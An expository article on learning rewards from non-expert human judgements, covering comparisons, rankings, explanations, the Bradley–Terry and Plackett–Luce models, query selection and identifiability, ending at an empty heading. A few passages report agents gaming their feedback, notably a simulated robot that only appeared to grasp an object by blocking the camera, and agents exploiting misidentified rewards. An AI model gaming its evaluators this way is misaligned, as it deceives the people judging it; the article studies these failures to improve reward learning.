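# Comparisons, rankings and explanations as ways for non-experts to tell learning agents what to do

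## Telling an agent what to do by judging its behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an *agent*, a program that chooses actions, learns a task by trial and error. Normally a designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that gives behaviour a number, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. For many tasks no one knows how to write such a rule, though almost anyone could say whether the agent had done well. In learning from human judgements, people judge what the agent does, and the system estimates a reward function from their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of this approach to two papers from 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, with the training of language models.

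The usual example is teaching an agent to make the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three joints, do a backflip. Anyone who watches a second or two of video can see whether the robot has gone over backwards and landed upright, but this is hard to write down as a reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes one that the company's researchers took two hours to write by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of one and three small bonuses, for height, for motor effort in the direction the joints are already turning, and for backward travel. The robot did flip, but the researchers thought it did so much less elegantly than a robot that learned from about 900 human answers to the question of which of two videos looked more like a backflip. Giving those answers took less than an hour. The researchers were the judges in both cases, so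 this is only a weak test of the method.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. One of the team wrote a reward function with terms for moving along a circle, staying in the plane of the loop and avoiding jerky commands. The same person then compared 1,000 pairs of short videos. Excluding ties, the reward function gave the preferred video the higher score in only 60.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent judgements, which a single round of comparisons cannot reveal, and some from the term for jerky commands, which concerns something viewers can barely see. Still, the drone that learned from the comparisons flew the loop both in simulation and in the air, and the team then taught it a vertical figure of eight without writing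 a reward function for it.

The obvious alternative to writing a formula is to show the agent what to do. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) points out that reward functions and demonstrations both take skill a trainer may lack. It compares the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete the coach could never match. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations are generally consistent with more than one reward function, that an agent learning from them struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. For example, a motorist who brakes late may well want a self-driving car that brakes early. Judging behaviour requires less of the trainer, so it suits the *non-expert*, a person who can recognise good behaviour but has no training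 in writing reward functions.

### The forms of judgement

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task, and a *clip* is a short piece of a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video. A *query* is one question to the person judging, whatever form the answer takes. Suppose a simulated car has approached the same junction four times, giving clips A, B, C and D. The judge is a passenger who wants a comfortable ride.

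| Form of judgement | The passenger's answer | Number of possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval label: a yes-or-no verdict on one item | "A is acceptable." | 2 |
| Rating: a grade on a scale for one item | "A gets 7 out of 10." | 10 |
| Comparison: which of two items is better | "A is better than B." | 2, or 3 with ties |
| Ranking: an ordering of three or more items | "A, then C, then B, then D." | 24 |
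| Explanation: anything added to a verdict to say why | "A is better than B, because B braked late." | No fixed limit |

The forms run roughly from the simplest to the richest, but the last column does not rise steadily. A rating from 1 to 10, the version in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), has more possible answers than a comparison, but a 7 means little unless one knows the judge's own scale. Two passengers may give the same ride a 7 and a 5, and either may grow stricter over an afternoon. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models each person as having private thresholds between grades, and concludes that ratings are a less efficient way than comparisons to put items in order, even if nobody ever makes a mistake. A comparison shows the judge the reference point on the screen, but it doesn't record how large the difference is. The judge gives the same answer,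 "A is better than B", whether B was slightly jerky or ended in a ditch.

Ranking four clips gives the results of six pairwise comparisons but takes more mental effort. An explanation can identify a *feature*, a measurable property of behaviour such as speed or distance from obstacles, which narrows down what the passenger cared about. Kaufmann and colleagues treat explanations that only mark what was important, such as a circle around the pedestrian in the picture, as a supplement to some other judgement, because they show what mattered to the judge but not whether the judge was pleased.

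Researchers apply the word "binary" both to approval labels and to comparisons, which causes some confusion. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort feedback along nine dimensions. On one dimension, a thumbs-up and a choice between two clips are both binary because each has two possible answers. On another, the thumbs-up is absolute and the choice is relative. If a passenger finds clips A and B both frightening, approval labels would reject both without showing the learner which was less bad, while a comparison would rank them without showing that both are unacceptable. Early in training, when nearly everything an agent does is poor, approval labels could be almost all "no". Metz and colleagues also note that people who bother to press the optional thumbs in chatbots may have unusually strong feelings about the answer.

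Judgements also differ in how much behaviour they cover. When a person judges a single action, such as one touch on the brake, it is clear which action the judgement applies to, but the person has to foresee where the action will lead and has to make a great many judgements. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that with simulated robots of non-human shape, people can hardly tell whether a given action in a given position is good, and find it more natural to compare stretches of behaviour.

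A person who judges a whole trajectory can see the outcome and doesn't have to predict it. But the learner then has to work out which of the many actions led to the judgement, a problem called *credit assignment*. Using short clips is a compromise between making the person predict and making the learner assign credit. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used clips of a second and a half for their simulated robots. Each clip contained 15 to 60 time steps, so the system had to assign credit across 30 to 120 steps from one comparison of two clips.

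Sometimes no way of spreading a judgement over individual moments works. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports teaching the Hopper robot a double backflip from 300 queries. Whether the robot is on its first or second rotation depends on what it did earlier, which a reward function that scores each moment by itself cannot take into account. An agent with such a reward function failed to learn the trick, but one whose reward took account of the history succeeded.

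### The training loop

The system of Christiano and colleagues, which later work on language models often cites as its starting point, runs as a cycle:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the system stores its trajectories.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the store and shows them to a person, who answers left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. A "can't tell" goes in the bin.
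3. The system fits a *reward model*, an estimate of the reward function, to all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the reward function.
5. Its behaviour changes, and the system shows clips of the new behaviour to the person.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for answers. The fourth step saves human effort because it needs no person. In the backflip example, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience with less than an hour of human judging. Choosing which clips to compare in the second step could, in principle, save more effort. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different samples of the answers, then asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than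 picking pairs at random.

The fifth step is needed because, when the team collected all the judgements at the start of training, the reward model had no examples of later behaviour and captured only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Fresh judgements correct such mistakes, provided the judge can see them. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but only appeared to do so, by placing its hand between the object and the camera. More judgements from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

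The third step needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward of clip A, summed over its time steps, and R(B) for that of clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

If the two clips have equal total reward, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both totals changes nothing. Comparisons therefore rank behaviour without showing when it is good enough, which is why the passenger could not use one to report that both clips were frightening.

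Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives A an advantage of 3 and the person picks A, the penalty is 0.05. If the person picks B, the penalty is 3.05, so answers to which the model assigned a low probability influence the fit most.

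The formula allows for many errors when the options are close and almost none when one is clearly better, but real judges sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 95% to about 91%. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the formula to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option.

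### Counting by the query or by the minute

Every such system has a *feedback budget*, the number of queries or minutes of a person's time available for training. The form of judgement that looks best can depend on whether the budget is measured in queries or minutes.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show this for a non-robot task, learning which words people regard as positive and which as negative. In one kind of query, the judge labelled a single word. In another, the judge picked the most positive (or most negative) of four words and labelled it. In a third, the judge ranked four words and marked where the positive ones end. The answers came from a *simulated judge*, a program that stands in for a person and answers from known scores, here scores that people had given the words. The response times came from a study with human participants.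 The last column is the response time multiplied by the number of queries.

| Query | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | about 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | about 51 |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 17.3 | 191 | about 55 |

Ranking is easily the best method per query, but picking one of four is slightly better per minute, by a margin too small to rely on. A more reliable finding is that ranking's lead over plain labels shrinks from nearly seven to one in queries to less than two to one in time. These ratios may not hold for judging behaviour, because clips take longer to watch than words take to read. Larger queries can also work better when the material is long. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on language tasks in which a judge has to absorb a lot of context before answering, so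 offering several options at once spreads that effort across them.

Clip length raises the same issue. Christiano and colleagues found that the system learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. When clips were very short, people spent much of their time understanding the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team aimed for the shortest length at which this happened.

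*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface in which the judge says which of two groups of clips is better. The system converts each answer into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. In tests with a simulated judge on six tasks, 400 ordinary comparisons gave 400 pairs, while 400 comparisons between groups chosen by the system gave 1,209 on average. Agents that learned from these groups scored 41% higher, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. When the team held the number of pairs equal, the system-chosen groups did worse than ordinary comparisons. A plausible reason is that some of the derived pairs are wrong, since one group can be better than another without every clip in it beating every clip in the other.

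The drop did not appear when the simulated judge, rather than the system, chose the groups. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend this version, and in their trial with expert users it yielded 86.7% more pairs than ordinary comparison in the same time. One of their own demonstrations, a double backflip, took 1,032 pairs and 34 minutes.

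## What comparisons and rankings can teach a learner in theory

### From search engines to reward models

Designers of search engines faced this problem before designers of learning agents. An engine must rank pages for each search, but nobody can write a formula for relevance. People can judge whether a page suits a search, however, and their clicks record what they chose. *Learning to rank* is the branch of machine learning that turns such judgements into a scoring function. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes this function as taking a list of features of a search and a page and returning a number. The engine then sorts pages by that number.

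*Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021) follows a 2009 division of the methods into three:

- *Pointwise* methods predict the grade each page received. They spend effort on getting the grades exactly right, when only the order matters.
- *Pairwise* methods predict which of two pages is better. Ten pages make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so searches with many graded pages dominate the training. When the pairs come from grades, one wrong grade also spoils every pair that includes the page.
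- *Listwise* methods train on the whole list, often to improve some measure of how good the list is. Such measures jump whenever two pages swap places, which makes them hard to optimise, so designers use smoother substitutes.

RankNet, a pairwise method from 2005, trains a neural network with what *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) calls a pairwise logistic loss. Christiano and colleagues later used the same penalty to fit rewards to choices between clips. To turn a scoring function into a reward model, one replaces the search query with the agent's situation or a question put to a language model, and the page with a clip or an answer. Language model training still borrows from search. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes one such training method, LiPO, which takes its penalty from a search technique that gives more weight to pairs that have a greater effect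 on the quality of the list.

### The pairs inside a ranking

The Plackett–Luce model is the usual listwise counterpart of Bradley–Terry. Write R1 for the reward of the item the judge ranks first, R2 for the second, and so on down to RK. The probability of the ranking is

P(ranking) = exp(R1) / [exp(R1) + … + exp(RK)] × exp(R2) / [exp(R2) + … + exp(RK)] × … × exp(R(K−1)) / [exp(R(K−1)) + exp(RK)].

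Suppose the passenger's four rides have rewards of 3 for A, 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for D. The passenger puts A first with probability 64%, then picks C from the remaining three with probability 67%, then prefers B to D with probability 73%. Multiplying these gives a probability of 31% for the ranking A, C, B, D, which is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings.

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) gives an equivalent description of the Plackett–Luce model. The judge forms an impression of each ride, equal to its reward plus a random error, and sorts the rides by impression. If the errors are independent and follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

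The model also implies that adding a new option never changes the odds between two old ones, which is doubtful for real people. A passenger choosing between a smooth ride and a fast one might pick each half the time. If a second fast ride, almost identical to the first, is added, the model predicts that the passenger will pick each of the three a third of the time. The passenger would probably still pick the smooth one about half the time. Most of the theorems below assume this model.

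Many systems don't use the formula. A ranking of K items contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four rides contains six. A designer can split the ranking into these pairs and fit each one as a separate Bradley–Terry answer. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note that OpenAI did this for its language model InstructGPT.

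Splitting a ranking into pairs loses the connection between them. If the passenger's impression of A was too favourable, that one error affects all three pairs that include A, but the split treats them as three independent pieces of evidence. Six independent answers have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

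This does little harm when the rankings are complete. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right reward if it is a weighted sum of known features, although with plenty of data the split gives somewhat less precise estimates. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) derives similar error bounds for the two. The full formula's theoretical advantage may not hold in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that, on the same rankings, Lee, Yi and Oh found the split faster to compute and got better results from it. When Katkuri and colleagues had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot arm, the two methods trained the arm about equally well.

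Splitting incomplete rankings into pairs is riskier. Suppose the passenger only sorts the four rides into a better two and a worse two, and the designer splits this into four pairs. If the passenger follows the model, A lands in the better half and D in the worse half about 36 times as often as the reverse, while the true odds of preferring A to D are 20 to 1. The learner would therefore exaggerate the difference, and more answers of the same kind would not correct it. Khetan and Oh discuss this failure in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) and work out which pairs to extract, and how to weight them, to avoid it.

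### What one answer is worth

Information theory measures these answers in *bits*. A learner gains one bit from a reliable yes or no when both were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. A full ranking of four clips has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits. Five well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort four clips, even though the ranking contains six pairwise comparisons.

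Mistakes reduce these amounts. If the judge picks the better of two options with probability p, and either order was equally likely beforehand, the answer carries

1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

about which is better. Under Bradley–Terry, p is 73% for options one reward unit apart and 95% for options three units apart.

| Answer | Bits about the order |
|---|---|
| Comparison, judge never errs | 1 |
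| Comparison, options three units apart | 0.72 |
| Comparison, options one unit apart | 0.16 |
| Ranking of four, judge never errs | 4.6 |
| Ranking of four, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.4 |

A learner needs more comparisons to tell which of two clips is better when the gap between them is small. To be right 95% of the time, it would have to take the majority of 11 independent comparisons for clips one unit apart, but would need only one comparison for clips three units apart. The 11 answers would probably have to come from different people, since one person who sees the same pair 11 times may just repeat the first answer.

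The last row applies Plackett–Luce to four clips when the learner knows the four rewards but not which reward belongs to which clip. Comparing two randomly chosen clips from the four would give 0.36 bits on average, so the ranking gives about four times as much information as one such comparison. If ranking four clips takes a person more than four times as long as comparing two, the comparisons are the better use of the time.

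### How many answers a learner needs

Saha and Gopalan ask how many rounds of questions a learner needs to rank n items when it knows nothing about them in advance and cannot use what it learns about one item to judge another. In each round, the learner chooses k items based on earlier answers, and the judge responds according to the Plackett–Luce model. Each item has a score, the exponential of its reward, scaled so that the best item scores 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a ranking that misorders two items only if their scores are within ε of each other.

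If the judge only names the best item of each set, the number of rounds grows in proportion to

(n / ε²) × ln(n / δ),

whatever the size of the set. Picking the best of ten is no faster than picking the better of two, apart from a constant factor. One of their algorithms makes the reason fairly clear. It measures every item against a single reference item. With sets of k, the algorithm needs only about n/k sets to cover all the items. But if the items in a set are similar, either the reference item or a given rival wins only about two rounds in every k, and the other rounds say nothing about that pair. Each set takes about k times as many rounds, which cancels the saving. An earlier paper, *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), reaches the same conclusion for the easier job of finding one item close to the best.

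If the judge instead puts the top m items of each set in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m. Saha and Gopalan prove matching lower bounds, so no algorithm of the kind they consider could improve on these rates. The factor is only approximate. With two items, naming the winner (m = 1) gives the same information as ordering both (m = 2), yet the formula predicts half as many rounds for the second. The result also doesn't cover how long the judge takes in each round.

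The theorem is consistent with the word-sorting results of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, in which picking one of four words and labelling it took far fewer queries than labelling single words. They didn't compare this method with choosing between pairs, and each pick also came with a label.

Most reward models can generalise from one item to another. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the learner has to find the weights. After n comparisons or complete rankings, the error in the estimated rewards is at most proportional to

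√[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many answers. The number of answers needed depends on the number of features but not on the number of clips in the world. This result does not cover learning the features, which real systems usually have to do as well.

It also doesn't show that longer rankings help. The bound for the full Plackett–Luce fit has an extra factor that grows with K, which taken literally would mean that longer rankings do harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved that the learner can need fewer queries as rankings get longer, if it chooses informative items. Zhu and colleagues also cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once, which limits the length of rankings in practice.

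A small average error in the estimated rewards doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A search engine sorts pages that already exist, but an agent looks for whatever scores highest, and an option that judges have rarely seen may score highest by mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which an agent that acts on the estimated rewards without adjusting them falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. They propose a pessimistic agent, which lowers its estimates for options the data cover poorly, so that the shortfall shrinks as the learner gets more comparisons.

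Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a shortcut common in training language models. The model writes N answers to a question, a judge names the best, and the system stores it as preferred to one of the others, either a random one or the worst. Pukdee and colleagues assume a judge who never errs. To keep the mathematics tractable, they first analyse a variant in which the system draws the rejected answer separately. With unlimited data, the learned reward then puts all answers in the right order. If F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than a given one, and no single answer is very common, that answer's learned reward is roughly

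(N − 1) × ln(F) + a constant.

The formula depends only on the answer's rank among the model's answers. An answer in the 90th percentile gets 0.7 more than one in the 45th when N is 2, and 10.4 more when N is 16, no matter how much better it is. When the system picks the rejected answer at random from the rest of the set, the learned reward approaches this formula as N grows. When it picks the worst answer, the learned reward approaches a different formula, which also depends only on rank but puts wider gaps between answers.

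A larger N widens the gaps between learned rewards, so the learner can make bigger errors before it gets an order wrong. But it concentrates the data on comparisons with the best answers and covers the middle of the range poorly. In tests on artificial data, a larger N was better when there were few labelled pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. In tests on answers from a real language model, with another reward model as the judge, a larger N never did worse, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

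Pukdee and colleagues conclude that designers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but whether this saves effort depends on how long it takes to find the best answer. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. The paper puts it at about log2(N), or four, which is the number of rounds. In their example, 2,048 tournaments would therefore take 30,720 comparisons to match what 8,192 ordinary comparisons achieved. The large N saves effort only if a judge can look over 16 answers and pick the best in less than four times the time a comparison takes. This may be realistic for pictures, but is less so for long texts.

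The advantage of a large N when labels are scarce is consistent with Saha and Gopalan's result because the two settings differ. Saha and Gopalan's judge makes mistakes, and their guarantee must hold even in the worst case, where many items are nearly equal and the winner of a large set is close to random. Pukdee and colleagues' judge always finds the best answer, and their learner can apply what it learns to similar answers.

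### Choosing what to ask

These rates can improve if the learner picks its questions well, which researchers call *active learning*. With a hundred clips, there are 3.9 million possible sets of four to ask about. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, select sets whose differences in features together cover as many directions as possible. The calculation needs only the features, so it can be done before anyone answers. To keep it manageable, their algorithm considers a random sample of the sets at each step. On one collection of language-model answers, the method cut the number of rankings needed to about a tenth.

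Other methods choose each question based on the answers so far. If the reward is again a weighted sum of features, each possible set of weights is a point in space, and an error-free comparison rules out every point on one side of a plane (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*). The natural strategy, called *volume removal*, is to ask the question whose plane cuts the remaining region in half, much as one guesses a number between 1 and 100 by starting at 50.

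This strategy can go badly wrong with real judges. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 cuts the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

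Volume removal even favours showing two identical clips. The method scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the candidate weights. If the clips are identical, every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half the probability from every candidate. The candidates keep their relative standing and the learner finds out nothing, yet Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher. They suggest that volume removal has worked in practice only because the software usually fails to find this solution.

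They propose maximising *information gain* instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function.

The second term measures how hard the question is for the judge. In the robot example, suppose the reward drops by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed. The learner has no idea how the person will answer "4.9 or 5.1?", so the first term is 1 bit. The person would be almost guessing too, so the second term is 0.993 bits, which leaves 0.007 bits of information. "2 or 8?" also cuts the range in half, but most people would find it easy, and it provides 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

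In a small study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot. They found the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal ones. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from the information-gain questions.

A learner that chooses questions by information gain will still end up asking hard ones, though. If it is already 95% sure of the order of two clips three units apart, asking about them yields only 0.17 bits, hardly more than the 0.16 bits from a pair one unit apart whose order is still unknown. As the learner becomes sure of the easy pairs, the most useful questions are about close pairs, which people get wrong most often. The calculation also relies on a model of how people make mistakes, so it will overvalue close pairs if people err on them more than the model assumes.

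Letting the judge answer "about equal" can make close pairs less of a problem. Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the Bradley–Terry model, with a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. With a threshold of 1, a judge who sees two equally good clips answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. In simulations, the option reduced wrong answers.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the learner stops when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty. The rule is optimal under their assumptions, but someone has to decide how much answering time one bit of information justifies.

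Finding the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so in practice the learner picks one question at a time without planning ahead. When each question is chosen to maximize information gain, this is provably not much worse than the best sequence. But the person has to wait while the computer works out each question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) presents a method that selects several questions at once, which shortens the wait and lets several people answer in parallel. The most informative questions at any moment tend to be nearly identical, so the method also looks for variety within each batch.

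### What comparisons leave open

Some facts about a reward function can't be learned from any number of comparisons. The simplest example is a constant added to every option's total reward, because only the differences between totals affect which option people choose. In language-model training, judges usually compare answers to the same question, so each question can have its own constant. The reward model may then score a bad answer to one question above a good answer to another without contradicting any judgement.

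Adding a constant to the reward at every time step can change what an agent does. Suppose all the clips that people compare are 30 steps long. Adding 1 per step raises every clip's total by 30, so it doesn't change any prediction about which clip people will choose. But if a delivery robot needs 200 steps for the direct route and 300 for a detour, the added reward favors the detour by 100. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, provided people judge a clip by adding up its rewards.

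*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what else about the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data. One result is that a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1, and if they do so 95% of the time, it is 3. The error rate therefore indicates the size of the gap. A perfect judge would prefer A every time in both cases, which reveals only the order.

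When outcomes are uncertain, knowing the order in which a person prefers them is not enough to choose the best action. Suppose a passenger prefers a smooth ride to a slow one and a slow one to a frightening one. One route is always slow, and another is smooth nine times in ten and frightening the rest of the time. If the smooth, slow and frightening rides are worth 10, 8 and 0, the risky route is better, with an average of 9. If the frightening ride is worth −100 instead, the order of the rides is the same, but the risky route averages −1 and the slow route is better.

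Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring how far apart two clips are in value from how often people err depends heavily on people making exactly the errors the model assumes. Someone who answers carelessly and someone who sees little difference between the clips can produce the same error rates. Even with the right model, large gaps are hard to measure. A preference rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% a gap of 6.9, and telling those rates apart takes thousands of answers. Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that this problem affects both Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry, but Plackett–Luce less.

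If people compare only whole trajectories, the learner also can't tell when the reward arrives. A reward function could add a bonus whenever the agent enters some position and subtract the same amount when it leaves. The two cancel over a whole trajectory, so no comparison would reveal them. This kind of change, called *potential shaping*, is usually harmless because it never alters which behaviour is best.

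A more serious gap concerns situations the judgements did not cover. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited judgements from one environment can leave several reward functions possible, and these may disagree about what to do in another. They recommend teaching in several environments. They also evaluate comparisons against demonstrations, assuming no mistakes. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed down the reward most, because they can cover bad behaviour as well as good. With only five queries, demonstrations did better, because each one shows that the action chosen at each step is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison rules out only the reward functions on one side of a single plane. If two features always occur together in the clips, comparing those clips cannot show which one the judge cares about.

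## What an explanation adds to a judgement in theory

### Features that always occur together

When two features always occur together, the learner can ask the judge for a reason. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm learning to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model that responds only to colour fits these answers perfectly. If the robot is later shown a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick up the small red one.

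More answers of the same kind don't help. Give each box a size of 1 if it is large and 0 if it is small, and a redness of 1 if it is red and 0 if it is blue. Let the reward be a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses about the weights on (size, redness): either they are (3, 0) and the person cares only about size, or they are (0, 3) and the person cares only about colour. The Bradley–Terry model gives these probabilities that the person picks the first box:

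| Boxes compared | If the weights are (3, 0) | If the weights are (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Large red or small blue | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Large blue or small red | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each answer multiplies the learner's odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under them. When the person picks the large red box over the small blue one, that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts undecided is still undecided after a thousand such answers.

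*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a result from Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities for all possible pairs of trajectories determine every trajectory's total reward, apart from a constant. Real training sets cover only some pairs, so this result doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues found that irrelevant features, errors in the judgements and information hidden from the learner can all make a learner more likely to settle on the wrong reward. Agents that pursued a wrong reward tended to move away from the behaviour in the training data, and ended up with a high learned reward and a low true one.

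### What a reason is worth

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your preference? Their model of the answer resembles Bradley–Terry. Write w_i for the weight of feature i, and D_i for how far apart the two options are on that feature, ignoring the sign. Then

P(the person names feature f) = exp(β × w_f × D_f) / Σ_i exp(β × w_i × D_i),

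where the sum runs over all the features. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person names features at random, and as β grows they name the feature that contributed most to the difference more and more reliably.

Take β = 1 and the large red and small blue boxes, which differ by 1 on each feature. If the weights are (3, 0), the person says "because of the size" with probability exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(0)], or 95%. If the weights are (0, 3), the probability is 5%. Hearing this answer multiplies the odds of (3, 0) over (0, 3) by about 20. Bare comparisons between those two boxes could not shift these odds, however many the person made.

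But one comparison of a large blue box with a small red one shifts the odds by exactly as much (second row of the table), without the person having to explain anything. An explanation therefore helps most when the learner cannot set up such a comparison. It may have only old recordings. The features may be hard to separate physically, as when a car that corners faster also leans more. Or the learner may not include colour among the possible reasons for the person's choice, so it would not select a large blue box to test it.

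*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for learners that can choose their questions. The robot starts from a person's demonstrations and works out which features the person taught well and which they neglected. It keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that features unrelated to the task have weights near zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it picks pairs that differ on those. The robot also tells the person which features to concentrate on, and assumes that they ignore the rest when they answer.

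The figure of 20 to 1 depends on the person naming the right feature 95% of the time. If they name the wrong one 30% of the time, "because of the size" shifts the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the information in the answer falls from 0.72 bits to 0.12. To get past 20 to 1, the learner would need four more answers of "size" than of "colour". That would typically take nine or ten answers, so one comparison of the right pair would be a much better use of the person's time.

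A learner that doesn't know about the 30% is worse off. If it assumes β = 1 and the first answer is wrong, it will favour the wrong feature by 20 to 1. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar problem in simulations of people who act irrationally in various ways. Using the standard model of noisy choice for all of them harmed the learner's estimates far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

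Basu and colleagues' formula treats the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are given, so a person can pick the wrong box and still name the right feature. The formula also works best for features that people want more of, because it makes them least likely to name a feature they want less of. Suppose someone picks the small blue box "because of the size". The natural reading is that they like small boxes, with weights of (−3, 0). But under the formula, this pair of answers is exactly as probable with weights of (3, 0), which would mean that the person likes large boxes and chose the small one by mistake, but gave the right reason. When Basu and colleagues estimate how reliable real people are, they ignore the sign of the whole product w × D, and the same answers then favour (−3, 0) by 20 to 1.

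### How many judgements one reason can replace

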